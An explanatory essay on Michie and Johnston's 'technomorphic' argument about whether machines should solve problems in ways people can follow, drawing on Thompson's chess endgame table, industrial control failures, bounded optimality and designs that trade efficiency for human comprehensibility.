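# The technomorphic argument: should machines solve problems in ways people can follow?

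## Background: chess tables and control rooms, 1977 to 1983

The method that makes the best use of a computer is often one that no person could carry out or would even recognise as sensible. Designers then have to decide whether it matters that people can't follow how the machine solves the problem.

From the late 1970s onwards, Donald Michie, a researcher in machine intelligence at Edinburgh, pressed the question of whether machines should solve problems in ways people can follow. He had long used games in his research. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) described a device of matchboxes and coloured beads that learned noughts and crosses by trial and error. In *Human Window on the World*, the third chapter of *The Creative Computer* (1984), Michie and Rory Johnston gave the name "technomorphic" to the view that a machine should solve problems in whatever way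 is most efficient for the machine. Much of their unease about that view began with a chess program.

### Thompson's table

The program played a single ending, king and queen against king and rook. With best play the queen's side wins from all but a few starting positions, and chess masters can usually force this win against any human opponent. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories wanted a program that played the ending perfectly. He had no complete set of rules for it, so he made the computer work out in advance what to do in every position.

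The computer did this backwards, starting from finished games. Niblett (1982), in *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*, a doctoral thesis that Michie supervised, gave a formal account of the procedure. Call the side with the queen White. The programmer first collects a set I₀ of positions with Black to move in which White has already reached the goal, which can be checkmate or simply the capture of the rook. The computer then builds further sets, I₁, I₂ and so on, by two alternating rules:

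- For odd n, Iₙ takes in every new position with White to move from which at least one legal move leads into Iₙ₋₁.
- For even n, Iₙ takes in every new position with Black to move from which some legal move leads into Iₙ₋₁ and every other legal move leads into a set that already exists.

The rules differ because White needs only one good move, while Black must have no escape. For example, a position belongs in I₂ if White can take the rook at once whatever Black does. The process stops when a pass through the positions adds nothing new. The number n then gives the length of the win in plies (a ply is one move by one player) if both sides play as well as possible. With the finished table, perfect play only requires White to move to the position with the lowest number and Black to the one with the highest. Any position outside the sets counts as infinitely far from a White win.

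The ending is small enough for this to be practical. Four pieces on 64 squares allow 64⁴ arrangements, or about 16.8 million. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, observed in a memo, *Notes on Queen and King vs. Rook and King* (1980), that the board's symmetry cuts this number roughly eightfold, to about two million. Counting each arrangement once with White to move and once with Black doubles this to about four million, the size of the table Thompson built. Niblett credited the earliest such database, from 1970, to Thomas Ströhlein.

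Michie and Johnston compared the technique to that of a schoolchild who finds squares easy and square roots hard. The child squares every number that might come up, writes down the results, and then finds any square root by reading the list in reverse. Thompson's computer likewise replaced the hard problem of finding a win from a given position with the easier one of stepping back from a win to the positions that lead there, repeating this until no positions remained.

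### Toronto, 1977

Thompson presented the program in Toronto in 1977, at a meeting of the International Federation for Information Processing. Niblett's thesis gives the year as 1978, but van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* quotes an account of the event that Michie wrote in October 1977. Two International Masters were present: Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion. Thompson invited them to play the side with the queen and show how to win. They tried many times and failed, although every position they faced was a theoretical win for their side.

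A style of defence that looked like bad chess defeated them. Players learn as a cardinal rule of this ending to keep the rook beside its king, because a rook on its own is easy to lose to a fork, in which the queen attacks king and rook at once, or to a similar tactic. The program repeatedly separated the two pieces. Niblett's explanation was that masters play by forming plans and avoid lines of play too tangled to analyse in terms of those plans. The rule is sound advice for people who play that way, but it has exceptions, and the table contained them wherever separating the pieces delayed defeat longest. Niblett and his colleagues in Edinburgh later found the same phenomenon in the ending of rook against knight.

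When Berliner and Day asked about the idea behind the defence, the answer was always "It's in the table." Thompson could not explain the idea, and the program could not generate an explanation.

For any position, one could have extracted a reason of a kind from the table, such as that this move holds out for forty plies and every alternative loses sooner. But that reason covers a single position, and a player who memorised it would be no better prepared for the next one. Tracing how the entry was computed adds little, because the table was built by repeating the same comparison some four million times. Michie's example of a proper answer was that White must now drive the enemy king to the edge of the board. This applies to a great many positions, and a player can use it to choose moves and to notice when something has gone wrong. The table held nothing of this sort, and Michie called what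 was missing a "conceptual interface".

The grandmaster Walter Browne supplied some evidence on whether players could have found such ideas for themselves. He played the side with the queen against Belle, Thompson's chess machine, with the same ending loaded. (Most accounts give the year as 1978, though an article in the *ICGA Journal*, *(Game-)tree searcher search*, has 1977.) In the first game he could have won within 31 moves. Chess allows a draw once fifty moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move, and Browne conceded the draw after 45, according to DavidMMIX in *Browne v Belle*. He then studied the ending and asked for another game. This time he won the rook on move 50, the last move available to him, as the newspaper columnist Rubery records in *Mark Rubery Chess*. DavidMMIX attributes the win to repeated zugzwang, a position that is safe until one has to move, over the final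 sixteen moves. So at least part of what the table contained fit a concept that players already had, though Browne had to find the fit, and one grandmaster is thin evidence for anything more general.

### Look-up and look-ahead

Thompson's program is almost pure look-up, which means solving a problem by retrieving a stored answer. A smaller example is the table for king and pawn against king that M. R. B. Clarke reported building in 1977. It had 98,304 entries (24 × 64 × 64), because the pawn can stand on any of 24 squares in one half of the board, the other half being a mirror image, and each king on any of 64. A program with this table plays the ending perfectly by finding the current position and reading off the move, which takes a lot of memory but almost no calculation.

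A program can also play the same ending by the opposite method, look-ahead, which requires it to store only the rules of chess. At each turn it tries every legal move, every possible reply, every answer to those replies, and so on to the end of the game. It then picks the move that gives it the best result against the opponent's best play. This takes hardly any memory, since the program tracks only the line it is examining, but it takes a lot of calculation, because the number of lines multiplies with every move.

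Solving queen against rook by search would take far too much computation. In his memo McCarthy guessed that White would usually have about ten plausible moves and Black about five that did not quickly lose the rook. Each full move would then multiply the number of lines by 50, giving about 10⁵¹ lines after thirty moves, while the complete table has four million entries. Many lines reach the same position by different routes, and a simple search analyses that position again each time. Niblett noted that for a given number of pieces, computing the table is faster than searching from every position, but the storage it needs grows exponentially with the number of pieces.

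A program can also combine a stored table with search. McCarthy wanted his program to fit into the main memory of one computer, so he proposed storing only those positions in which the number of moves to a win was even, or divisible by four or six. From any other position, the program would search a short way ahead until it reached a stored one. He thought it could search six plies ahead, perhaps eight. This is a neat way to save memory by calculating more, but it doesn't help a human reader, because the search is unreadable and the table it leads to is unexplained.

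Van Emden and Vellino describe two intermediate designs that help the reader. One replaces the table with rules. The programmer (or a learning program) finds features shared by the positions that call for a certain move, and writes a rule that tests for those features and gives the move. The other design divides the ending into a series of smaller games, each with its own goal, such as confining the enemy king. The program selects the goal that suits the position and searches only far enough to reach it. If six goals of five moves each replaced one search of thirty moves, McCarthy's figures would give about two billion lines instead of 10⁵¹. That is still far too many for a person to examine, but a chess player can state the goals, and can shorten the searches further with more knowledge of the game.

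They also argue that these middle designs should cost the least. Storing intermediate results speeds up a search and compression shrinks a table, but both have diminishing returns, so a mixed design would use fewer resources than either extreme. If computers came in every size and price, the cheapest one able to play the ending would run a design near the middle of the range. But they concede that no such market exists for this ending, because the weakest computer on sale can already hold the entire table. In practice, then, nobody had an economic reason to prefer the design with goals in it.

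### The human window

Michie called the part of this range that suits people the "human window". In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, a sequel to the matchbox paper, Michie (1982) began with the usual aims of machine learning, which are to make stored information more accurate, more plentiful, or cheaper and faster to deliver. He added the aim of making it intelligible to the user.

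The definition that van Emden and Vellino report from this paper uses two tests. A method is human-intelligible if a person can understand why it works, and human-executable if a person can carry it out. Pure look-ahead is intelligible but not executable. The rules of chess and the principle that one side's gain is the other's loss are short, and anybody can check that a program applies them correctly, but nobody can hold more than a few layers of move and countermove in mind. A child could play from a printed look-up table but would not know why any move was good, so pure look-up passes only the test of executability. Between these extremes, methods stay intelligible for some distance from the look-ahead end and executable for some distance from the look-up end. The human window is the region where these two ranges overlap. Whether they overlap has to be settled for each task, and Michie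 regarded finding this out as part of the work of machine intelligence.

Michie and Johnston defined the window differently two years later. They drew a scale with processing at one end and memory at the other, and placed the window in the narrow band where a program needs about as much of each as a human being has. This definition is based on quantity, and both extremes fall outside the window because they exceed human scale. A person who asks "why?" gets too little information from a look-up program and too much from a look-ahead program, whose full answer is a tree of perhaps a hundred million positions.

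The two definitions differ on the extremes. In 1982 Michie counted look-ahead as intelligible because he was thinking of the short program, but in 1984 he and Johnston counted it as inscrutable because they were thinking of the record of everything the program did. Look-up likewise went from something a person could carry out, given the printed directory, to something beyond human memory. The later definition has the advantage of being measurable, in stored items and steps of calculation, but it is the weaker of the two. A short list of arbitrary numbers, or a brief formula that nobody can interpret, would require little memory and processing and still mean nothing to its user. A method may have to fit within human limits of memory and calculation for a person to follow it unaided, but fitting within them does not guarantee that the method makes sense. The 1982 definition makes understanding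 a separate condition, though it does not specify how to test for it.

### The steel mill and the reactor

A chess master who loses a won ending suffers only embarrassment. Michie and Johnston asked readers to imagine two supervisors of a factory, a transport network or a defence system when the machine running it does the equivalent of separating its king and rook. The supervisors have to decide whether the machine is malfunctioning or has found something better than they would have thought of, and if it runs on a table, they cannot tell. Two industrial episodes persuaded Michie that this problem already existed.

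In 1975 the Dutch company Estel Hoogovens installed a highly automated hot-strip mill at IJmuiden, near Amsterdam. Such a mill thins a hot slab of steel by passing it through a series of rollers. The steel lengthens as it thins, so each set of rollers must turn faster than the one before, and an error in the speeds can bring the line to a very expensive stop. The process seemed ideal for computer control because accurate mathematical models of it existed. The company kept human operators to supervise the computer and to override it if they suspected a fault. The mill's output fell below that of plants with traditional controls.

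Van Emden and Vellino, following Hedley Voysey's 1977 report in *New Scientist*, describe the dilemma of operators at a computer-controlled mill. The operators could not make sense of how the line behaved under computer control, and were tempted to step in when the computer was running the mill more accurately than they could. They learned from this to stand back, but then failed to step in when it was necessary. Some became so unsure of themselves that they at times left the control pulpits altogether.

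This is the nearest industrial parallel to Toronto, since the operators did not fully understand the control theory in the programs and so could not tell a good unfamiliar action from a bad one. The parallel is imperfect because the designers had also enclosed the path of the steel, so the operators could not see the material they were supposed to be working on. Consultants from the British Steel Corporation blamed the interface between operator and machine. They recommended closer contact with the process, and displays that would help operators understand the automation's decisions instead of merely indicating the state of the line. These changes would have provided better information about the existing controller, but the episode does not show whether a controller built on more familiar principles would have done better still.

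At Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, the displays were much more clearly at fault. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a small valve stuck and shut off the plant's secondary cooling water. The reactor core began to overheat, and a relief valve then stuck open and released radioactive water and steam. Between 100 and 200 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The shift supervisor recalled that just about every alarm on one panel had been lit. A government inspector who was in the control room later told Congress that he had been unable to follow events and had missed an indication that hydrogen had exploded. President Carter's commission of inquiry concluded that the incident became a serious accident mainly because the operators acted inappropriately, and that they did so because they were confused.

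Michie and Johnston concluded from the accident that designers must make every detail of a technical system comprehensible to the people who run it, but the evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The operators at Three Mile Island faced so many warning lights, print-outs and meter readings that nobody could pick out the ones that mattered. A better arrangement of the panels might have fixed much of this without changing how the plant regulated itself. No computer there had reached a sound decision by a route the operators could not follow. The accident is relevant to one method of reasoning, look-ahead, and Michie and Johnston also applied it there. A program that answered "why?" by printing its whole search tree would leave its user in much the same position as the operators, with all the information but no way to use it.

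## The argument of 1984 in its strongest form

Michie and Johnston present the technomorphic view in a single paragraph of *Human Window on the World*, as the speech of an imaginary engineer. The engineer claims that a machine's way of playing chess, predicting the weather, controlling a plant or scheduling routes "is bound to be different and ought to be different" from a person's. Anatoly Karpov, the world chess champion at the time, could not build a tree of a million positions in his head, and the best meteorologists could not solve partial differential equations in theirs. The engineer regards these limits as defects and sees no reason for a programmer to copy them.

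Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Machines and brains have different cost profiles. (A cost profile is the set of relative prices that a problem-solver pays for calculation, storage and communication.)
2. Methods that make the best use of different cost profiles will diverge.
3. The most efficient method for the machine is the one we should want.
4. Programmers therefore have no reason to copy the way people solve the problem.

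The speech combines a prediction that machines will use different methods from people with a recommendation that they should. The prediction rests on the claims about what machines and people can each do efficiently, and the recommendation rests on the third step, a claim about what is worth wanting. One can accept the prediction and reject the recommendation. The recommendation could also hold if the prediction failed, since an engineer who cared only about efficiency would use a human method wherever it was the most efficient. The prediction matters because if the most efficient method were always one that people could follow, nobody would have to choose between efficiency and intelligibility.

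Michie and Johnston stated the view to answer it, but they first conceded a lot to it. They agreed that the "technomorph" is right about how to get the most out of the machine. They also accepted the prediction, and held that machine-oriented criteria cannot be reconciled with easy communication of concepts between people and machines. They exempted a large class of tasks from their objection. If a program schedules a job better than a human project director could, they wrote, the director will have little desire to look into its workings, and it can be a complete black box. People had long lived with opaque machines for tasks of low to middling complexity without ill effects. The disagreement therefore concerns harder and more important tasks, and the assumption that machine efficiency is all that matters in them.

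### What thinking costs a brain

The claim that brains and machines differ in which operations are easy for them is empirical. In the next chapter of *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston supported it with estimates from psychological research, which they thought accurate to within about 50 per cent.

| Quantity | Estimate for a human brain |
|---|---|
| Information carried by one input or output channel | 30 bits a second |
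| Most information explicitly stored by age 50 | 10¹⁰ bits |
| Mental discriminations during intellectual work | 18 a second |
| Addresses held in short-term memory | 7 |
| Time to reach a "chunk" in long-term memory | 2 seconds |
| Transfer of a chunk's elements to short-term memory | 3 a second |

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so thirty bits are enough to pick out one portrait from a billion. A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as a unit, such as a familiar arrangement of chess pieces.

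Other estimates are similar. Calvin University's *Human Abilities*, a course reading on a standard model of the mind as an information processor, gives about 70 milliseconds for one cycle of thought, with a range from 30 to 100. That is 10 to 33 cycles a second, a range that includes Michie and Johnston's 18. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), a review of measurements of human performance, puts the information rate of behaviour as a whole at about 10 bits a second. For example, a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute makes ten keystrokes a second, and each keystroke carries only about one bit because English is so predictable.

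The channel figure provides a check on the storage figure. A person who took in 30 bits every second for fifty years, without sleeping or forgetting anything, would accumulate about 4.7 × 10¹⁰ bits. The upper limit of 10¹⁰ bits is about a fifth of that, which seems reasonable and may be generous. Landauer (1986), in *Some Estimates of the Quantity of Learned Information in Long-term Memory*, used measured rates of learning and forgetting to estimate around 10⁹ bits, a tenth of that limit.

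These numbers describe deliberate thought, but a brain does much more. The senses take in about 100 million times more information than behaviour expresses, according to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, and nobody has a good explanation for the gap. Van Emden and Vellino doubted that anyone could convert the slow, parallel firing of vast numbers of neurons into an equivalent number of processor cycles. So the table would be a poor guide to everything a brain computes. But people use deliberate thought to follow a method step by step, so these are the right figures for that purpose.

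Karpov could not examine a million positions within these limits. Even if he could judge each position with a single discrimination, a million at 18 a second would take more than fifteen hours. He would also have to keep his place in the tree with a short-term memory of seven items. The Cray 1, a leading supercomputer of the period, executed eighty million instructions a second, more than four million times the human rate. An instruction and a mental discrimination aren't the same unit, but with a ratio that large the difference hardly matters.

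The brain's weaknesses relative to a computer are uneven, so the most efficient method can differ between them. If a machine were a million times better than a brain at both calculating and remembering, the trade-off between calculation and memory would be the same for each, and so would the most efficient method. Michie and Johnston pointed out that a brain works things out at about the same rate as it takes them in from outside. It therefore cannot store a few compact principles and quickly deduce the rest when needed, as a fast computer can, and has to rely on a large stock of things it already knows.

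One of their examples was Alexander Aitken, a mathematician at Edinburgh and a celebrated mental calculator. His children asked him to multiply 987,654,321 by 123,456,789. He saw at once that 81 times the larger number is 80,000,000,001. He multiplied the smaller number by this, which takes little more than multiplying by eight and adding, and then divided by 81. This took about half a minute. The psychologist Ian Hunter, who studied him, found that Aitken carried out his sums no faster than other people. His advantage was a huge store of facts about numbers, which he used to plan calculations that needed very little arithmetic.

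A computer has no use for Aitken's trick, because it can do the long multiplication in a few hundred elementary steps and looking for a shortcut would waste time. So the best methods for Aitken and for the machine do differ, as the argument predicts. However, children learn the machine's method at school. A method can be impractical for a brain to carry out and still be easy to understand, so evidence that methods differ is not in itself evidence that people cannot follow them.

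The engineer had a better case in chess. According to the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, whose work Michie and Johnston cite, chess masters look no further ahead than ordinary players. They usually stop at six or seven half-moves and consider perhaps thirty positions in all. Their strength comes from knowing past games and positions. Thompson's machine Belle had little chess knowledge, but it examined several million positions before each move and could beat 499 of every 500 players. A programmer who had limited Belle to thirty well-chosen positions would have given up its one great advantage and would have had to supply a master's knowledge to compensate.

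### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian later gave an exact form to the idea of the most efficient method. They objected that artificial intelligence had adopted an ideal of rationality that no real machine could meet, and were not concerned with whether people can understand programs. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected value, given what it has observed. But finding that action takes time, and the situation can change in the meantime. A chess program could find the best move by searching every line to the end of the game, but it would run out of time long before it finished.

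Their alternative, which they called bounded optimality, begins with the machine. Let M be the machine and E the environment, or range of environments, in which it will work. When M runs a program l in E, a certain history of events results. The designer has a utility function U, which assigns a value to each possible history. If there are several possible environments, the designer takes the average value over them, weighted by their probabilities. The result is the value of the program, V(l, M, E). The bounded-optimal program is then

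l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all programs l that M can run.

The bounded-optimal program is the one with the best expected results among all those that this machine can run. The definition needs no separate penalty for thinking time, because a slow program acts late and this already worsens its results. Russell and Subramanian gave the example of a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory. It can hold any of 2^(2²⁶) different programs, of which a much smaller number play legal chess. At least one of these has the best expected score under tournament conditions, though they admitted they could not yet say which.

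They described the result as a "machine-dependent standard of rationality", and one of their simplest theorems illustrates this dependence. Suppose a program has a fixed deadline and several decision rules to choose from, each with a known running time and decision quality. The best program uses the highest-quality rule that finishes in time. Elsewhere in the paper, they use three rules with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take two, five and seven seconds. With a six-second deadline, the best program uses the 0.5 rule. On a machine twice as fast, the 0.7 rule takes only three and a half seconds and becomes the best choice. On a machine half as fast, only the 0.2 rule finishes in time.

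The trade-off between memory and calculation was the same on all three machines, so a difference in speed was enough to change the best method. This supports the engineer, who mentioned constraints as well as trade-offs. Deadlines and memory limits rule out some methods whatever the trade-off is. The trade-off also differs between brains and computers. A computer with eight megabytes holds about 67 million bits, about 1/150 of the 10¹⁰ bits that Michie and Johnston allowed a brain, but it calculates millions of times faster than any person.

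Bounded optimality also provides a short proof of the engineer's main point. A program counts as comprehensible if a suitably trained person can follow its steps and use them to predict or correct what the machine does. The comprehensible programs that M can run are a subset of all the programs it can run, so the best comprehensible program cannot be better than the best program overall. A designer who insists on a comprehensible program may therefore lose some value but cannot gain any. The loss, if there is one, is the comprehensibility cost.

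The proof is sound, but it compares the best program of all with the best comprehensible one, and designers rarely know either. They can examine only a tiny fraction of the candidates. A team that sticks to designs it understands can see why a design fails and repair it, so it may well end up with a better program than a team that searches everywhere for the same length of time. The proof guarantees that a program at least as good as the best comprehensible one exists, but it provides no way to find it.

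But the definition does not favour programs that make sense to people. Russell and Subramanian discussed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a philosophy department that has limited time to settle on a workable procedure for admitting doctoral students. They agreed with Dennett that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating".

### How different do the costs have to be?

The engineer's speech describes methods suited to two contrasting cost profiles as "doomed to diverge". Whether they do depends on which methods are available and how much the profiles differ. The made-up example below shows this with three programs that play the same chess ending equally well. One searches, one uses rules built from chess concepts, and one looks up its move in a table with as many entries as Thompson's. The other quantities are illustrative. The last three columns give each program's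 total cost at three different prices for a calculation step, in units of the price of one memory unit.

| Program | Steps | Memory units | Cost if a step costs 1 | Cost if a step costs 100 | Cost if a step costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 10⁹ | 10³ | 1 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
| Rules | 10⁴ | 10⁴ | 20,000 | 1.01 million | 10.01 million |
| Table | 1 | 4 × 10⁶ | 4 million | 4 million | 4 million |

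When a step and a unit of memory are given equal weight, the rules use 1/200 of the resources the table does. When a step is given 100 times the weight, the rules still use only about a quarter as much as the table. So the same program, the one people can follow, would be best for two problem-solvers whose relative weights differ a hundredfold. When a step has 1,000 times the weight, the table uses the fewest resources of any program, and a designer who insisted on the rules would need about 2.5 times as much.

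The best program changes from rules to a table when one step counts as much as about 399 units of memory. It changes from rules to search only when a step counts less than about a hundred-thousandth of a unit. Between these two points, the weight of a step can vary by a factor of more than 40 million while rules remain the best choice. But a machine on which a step counts as 300 units and another on which it counts as 500 would use different programs, although their weightings are nearly the same. Two machines' methods diverge only if their weightings fall on opposite sides of a point where the best program changes. This is more likely when the weightings are far apart, but not guaranteed.

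Because the example has only three programs, it makes divergence look rarer than it is. In practice, a designer could speed up the rules by storing a few common results, or shrink the table by calculating some of its entries. With enough of these intermediate designs, almost any change in prices would make a slightly different program the cheapest. "Doomed to diverge" would then be nearly always true, but the divergence might be trivial. There is a real conflict only if the divergence is large enough to move the cheapest method outside the human window, the range of methods that people can both understand and carry out.

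The example also takes the cost of each step as given. Michie had written in 1982 that the relative costs of calculation and memory determine the best compromise between them, but those costs depend on how people use the program. The owner buys the memory once and pays for the calculation at every move, so a table becomes more attractive the more the program runs. Comparing the two costs also requires a common unit. Money is the obvious choice, though Winchell (2025), in *Can machines think efficiently?*, prefers energy for comparing machines with people, and the most efficient method may depend on which unit is used.

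### When human concepts are the cheaper option

Van Emden and Vellino generalised this kind of comparison, which led them to argue that a program with human-like concepts should need the least computing resources overall to play queen against rook. Each program that can do a given task is a point on a graph, with processor cycles on one axis and memory on the other. If we remove every program that uses more of one resource and no less of the other than some alternative, the rest form what economists call a Pareto frontier, along which one can save calculation only by using more memory, and the reverse. With both axes on a logarithmic scale, this frontier curves towards the origin, because each successive saving in one resource requires a larger increase in the other.

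The computers that a fixed sum of money can buy, plotted by speed and memory, also form a frontier, but it curves away from the origin. If the sum is very small, the two frontiers don't meet, and no computer at that price can do the task. As the sum increases, they eventually touch at a point that gives the cheapest computer that can do the task and the program it has to run. Because the frontiers curve in opposite directions, this point should lie near the middle, among the programs built from rules or intermediate goals. Van Emden and Vellino remarked that bringing in concepts that mean something to a chess player "saves dollars".

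This result is more awkward for the engineer than any appeal to human values, because it uses the engineer's own criterion. It also conflicts with Michie and Johnston's concession that performance must be sacrificed for transparency. Van Emden and Vellino suggested that brains and computers face sufficiently similar limits on performance, which in effect denies the argument's first premise. They didn't need to deny it, because in the example with three programs, problem-solvers with very different resource demands could still do best with the same rules.

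The statistician I. J. Good (1966) had made a related argument, that meaning must have arisen in the brain for reasons of economy. He thought economy would matter at least as much in building the first ultraintelligent machine, because it would probably be so expensive, and that its designers would therefore have to take meaning seriously. But he added that they might not need to know much about it in detail, since an artificial neural network would largely take care of it. His argument gives a reason to expect an economical machine to have concepts of some kind, but less reason to expect it to have ours, because concepts that save effort for a brain need not save effort for a machine with different strengths.

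Van Emden and Vellino's argument has a similar weakness. The shape of the frontier favours designs that mix calculation with memory, but many such designs contain nothing that a chess player would recognise. Examples include McCarthy's proposal to store part of the table and search the rest of the way, and the "memo function", which Michie himself introduced in 1968 and which speeds up a program by saving results instead of recalculating them. A compressed table also sits between the extremes and is even harder to read than an ordinary one. Showing that concepts save money would require showing that programs with concepts beat these other mixtures, and van Emden and Vellino drew their frontier without measuring the cost of any of them.

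Since any real computer can hold the whole table for the ending, they turned to a task that still demands a lot of computing power, playing a full game of chess at a rating of 2700, the level of a strong grandmaster. A complete table is not feasible because the roughly 10⁵⁰ positions, at ten bytes each, would take up 10⁵¹ bytes. A program that knew only the rules and searched to the end of the game would need about 10,000 bytes for its code but an impossible amount of time. Any workable program has to lie between these two extremes. The cheapest computers on sale when they wrote were not powerful enough to run one, so for this task the choice of design did affect how much money the computer would cost.

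The programs people built for this task were not comprehensible. Van Emden and Vellino discussed Deep Fritz, a commercial program of grandmaster strength, and imagined a tournament in which players could consult it. It could alert a grandmaster to a blunder by displaying the opponent's best reply. But if the grandmaster had a reasonable move in mind and the program had found a better one, it could display the move but not give the reasons that might persuade him to play it. They wrote that a program with both Deep Fritz's strength and the ability to give reasons had yet to be built. As they expected, relying on search alone or stored knowledge alone had required too many computing resources, but the programs that mixed the two were no easier to follow. Concepts that people can use are sometimes the most efficient option for the machine, but a designer who cares about them can't count on it.

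### What the argument takes for granted

The third premise, that we should want whatever is most efficient for the machine, does not depend on these calculations. If efficiency is the only aim, the engineer is right by definition, whether the best program is a table or a set of rules. If the designer has other aims, the designer has to weigh even a large saving against whatever is lost. The machine determines which programs are possible, but not what anyone should want from them. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the utility function is external to the agent and its environment, and defines the problem that the designer has to solve.

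In some cases the engineer could take account of human understanding while still aiming for efficiency. The operators of the steel mill at IJmuiden were part of the control program's environment. A controller may choose better roller speeds than another and still produce less steel if the operators misread what it is doing and intervene at the wrong moment. The best program for a mill with human supervisors may therefore differ from the best program for a mill that runs alone. An engineer who ignores the supervisors makes a mistake by his own standards, and he can correct it by including them in his description of the environment.

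This correction works only for effects that the designer can foresee and put a value on. Russell and Subramanian defined utility over the history of the environment, so two programs that always take the same actions at the same times have the same value, even if only one is readable. Somebody might still prefer the readable one, to learn from it or to be able to find a kind of fault that nobody has thought of. They would then have to make comprehensibility a separate requirement and accept any resulting loss of utility.

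Michie and Johnston gave a small example of how an aim the designer left out can change which design is best. An engineer building a robot with colour vision might divide the spectrum with whichever filters are cheapest or most convenient. The human retina has three types of colour receptor, which respond roughly to red, green and purplish-blue, so the robot's divisions will probably not match the ones people see. This doesn't matter if the robot sorts parts on its own, and the cheap filters are then the right choice. They become a problem once a person has to tell the robot which colour to pick up, and the engineer can't learn from the price of the filters whether anyone will need to do that.

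## The reply: human understanding as a second criterion, 1984 to 1997

In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston replied that the engineer's only mistake was to assume that machine efficiency is the sole criterion of a good design. The program that makes the best use of a computer is usually no help to people as a description of the problem. Where people need such a description, a program must meet a second criterion, that they can understand it.

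Michie and Johnston gave two reasons why people might need to follow a machine's reasoning. The first is that some problems are too hard for a person or a machine to solve alone, so the two have to work together, using concepts that both can use. The second is that some tasks put lives or the running of the economy at stake. They imagined an air-defence computer that suddenly reports twenty Russian missiles on their way. Before he acts, the officer in charge must be able to ask for the computer's grounds and reject them. Michie and Johnston wanted the decisions of such systems to be "refutable" as well as open to inspection.

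These two reasons call for different kinds of understanding. A chemist who works with a program on an unsolved problem needs general ideas that carry over to the next problem, while the officer needs the evidence for a single decision and a way to check it. A list of the radar stations that had detected the missiles might serve him better than an account of how the program reasons. So the second reason supports a weaker conclusion than Michie and Johnston's, namely that somebody must be able to check a machine's important decisions. A comprehensible method is one way to allow this.

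### Why an explanatory front end is not enough

Michie and Johnston argued that a program's structure determines whether anyone can explain what it does. An explanation has to refer to the things the program works with. If those are four million table entries, or the variables in a weather model's differential equations, no wording will turn them into ideas that a supervisor already has. Michie and Johnston therefore rejected the idea of keeping an efficient program and adding software to explain it. They compared this to giving people in Dover powerful telescopes to see the Eiffel Tower, which is hidden by the curve of the earth. They concluded that designers have to change how programs represent problems, since people cannot change how they think.

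Some builders of expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge and apply it to new cases, took the opposite view. Slatter, in *Cognitive Emulation in Expert System Design*, describes how they collect a specialist's knowledge as separate facts and rules, then compile it into a faster form, such as a decision tree. The system translates between this form and a more natural one for the user. This can work because the readable version came first and the designers know how the compiler changed it. Thompson's table never had a readable version, so the argument against front ends is convincing for programs like it that were efficient and opaque from the start, but much less so for programs that began as readable facts and rules.

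Michie and Johnston's own proposal was "soft automation", which meant designing control systems to fit human ways of thinking. They started from rule-based expert systems, because the rules use a specialist's concepts and the system can display them as explanations. They also considered how teams of factory robots should signal to one another. Speech is a slow channel for machines, and wires, radio or infra-red beams would all work, but Michie and Johnston preferred synthesised speech so that human supervisors could overhear it. Work at Edinburgh had shown this to be feasible.

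They expected that the law might eventually enforce the second criterion. Governments already required certificates of roadworthiness for cars, and had later begun to check for intolerable noise and poisonous fumes. They suggested that an authority might one day similarly refuse to certify a computing system that large numbers of people depend on if nobody could understand its strategies.

### Can designers afford it?

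Michie and Johnston held that designers must give up some performance for transparency, and that they can accept this loss because machines keep getting cheaper while human labor does not.

Invented figures show how this is supposed to work. An opaque controller uses £100,000 of computing a year, and a comprehensible one uses £300,000. Supervisors' misunderstandings of the opaque controller cost another £50,000 a year, mostly in wasted human time, so its total cost is £150,000, half that of the comprehensible one. If the price of computing falls by nine-tenths, the opaque controller costs £60,000 a year, £10,000 for computing and £50,000 for misunderstandings. The comprehensible one costs £30,000, even though it still needs three times as much computing.

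This reasoning fails if extra hardware cannot make up for what the designer has given up. If a comprehensible weather model forecasts less accurately however long it runs, cheaper computers will not close the gap. Falling prices also make opaque methods easier to adopt. Michie and Johnston, who relied on falling prices to make comprehensible programs affordable, warned in the same chapter that the collapsing price of memory would tempt people to build enormous, incomprehensible tables of answers in every subject.

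### Constraint, weight or condition

There are at least three ways to add a second criterion to a design. In the notation of bounded optimality, let V(l) be the value of a program l on a given machine and C(l) be a measure of how well people can follow it.

- **A hard constraint.** The designer rejects every program for which C(l) falls below a fixed minimum, and picks the one with the highest V(l) from the rest.
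- **A weight.** The designer picks the program with the highest V(l) + λC(l), where λ is the amount of performance that a unit of comprehensibility is worth.
- **A condition on the task.** The designer applies one of these rules to certain kinds of task and considers only V(l) for all others.

Suppose that an opaque program scores 100 for performance and 0 for comprehensibility, a partly readable one scores 95 and 0.6, and a fully readable one scores 80 and 0.9. If the designer sets a constraint that comprehensibility must be at least 0.8, only the fully readable program qualifies. If the designer instead adds λ times comprehensibility to performance, the opaque program wins when λ is below about 8, the partly readable one when λ is between about 8 and 50, and the fully readable one when λ is above 50. Under this weighted rule, a large enough gain in performance can always outweigh comprehensibility.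 If the opaque program's performance doubled to 200, for example, it would beat both of the others unless λ was above about 133, whereas the constraint would exclude it however well it performed.

The 1984 text best supports reading human understanding as a hard constraint that applies only to certain tasks. Michie and Johnston called an open box "essential" for some applications and let a scheduling program be as much of a black box as its designer liked. They thought difficulty and responsibility were reasons to require a program to stay within the human window, and refusing a certificate is also a yes-or-no decision. They called the loss of performance economically acceptable to assure designers that they could accept the constraint, and did not say how much performance should be given up for how much understanding.

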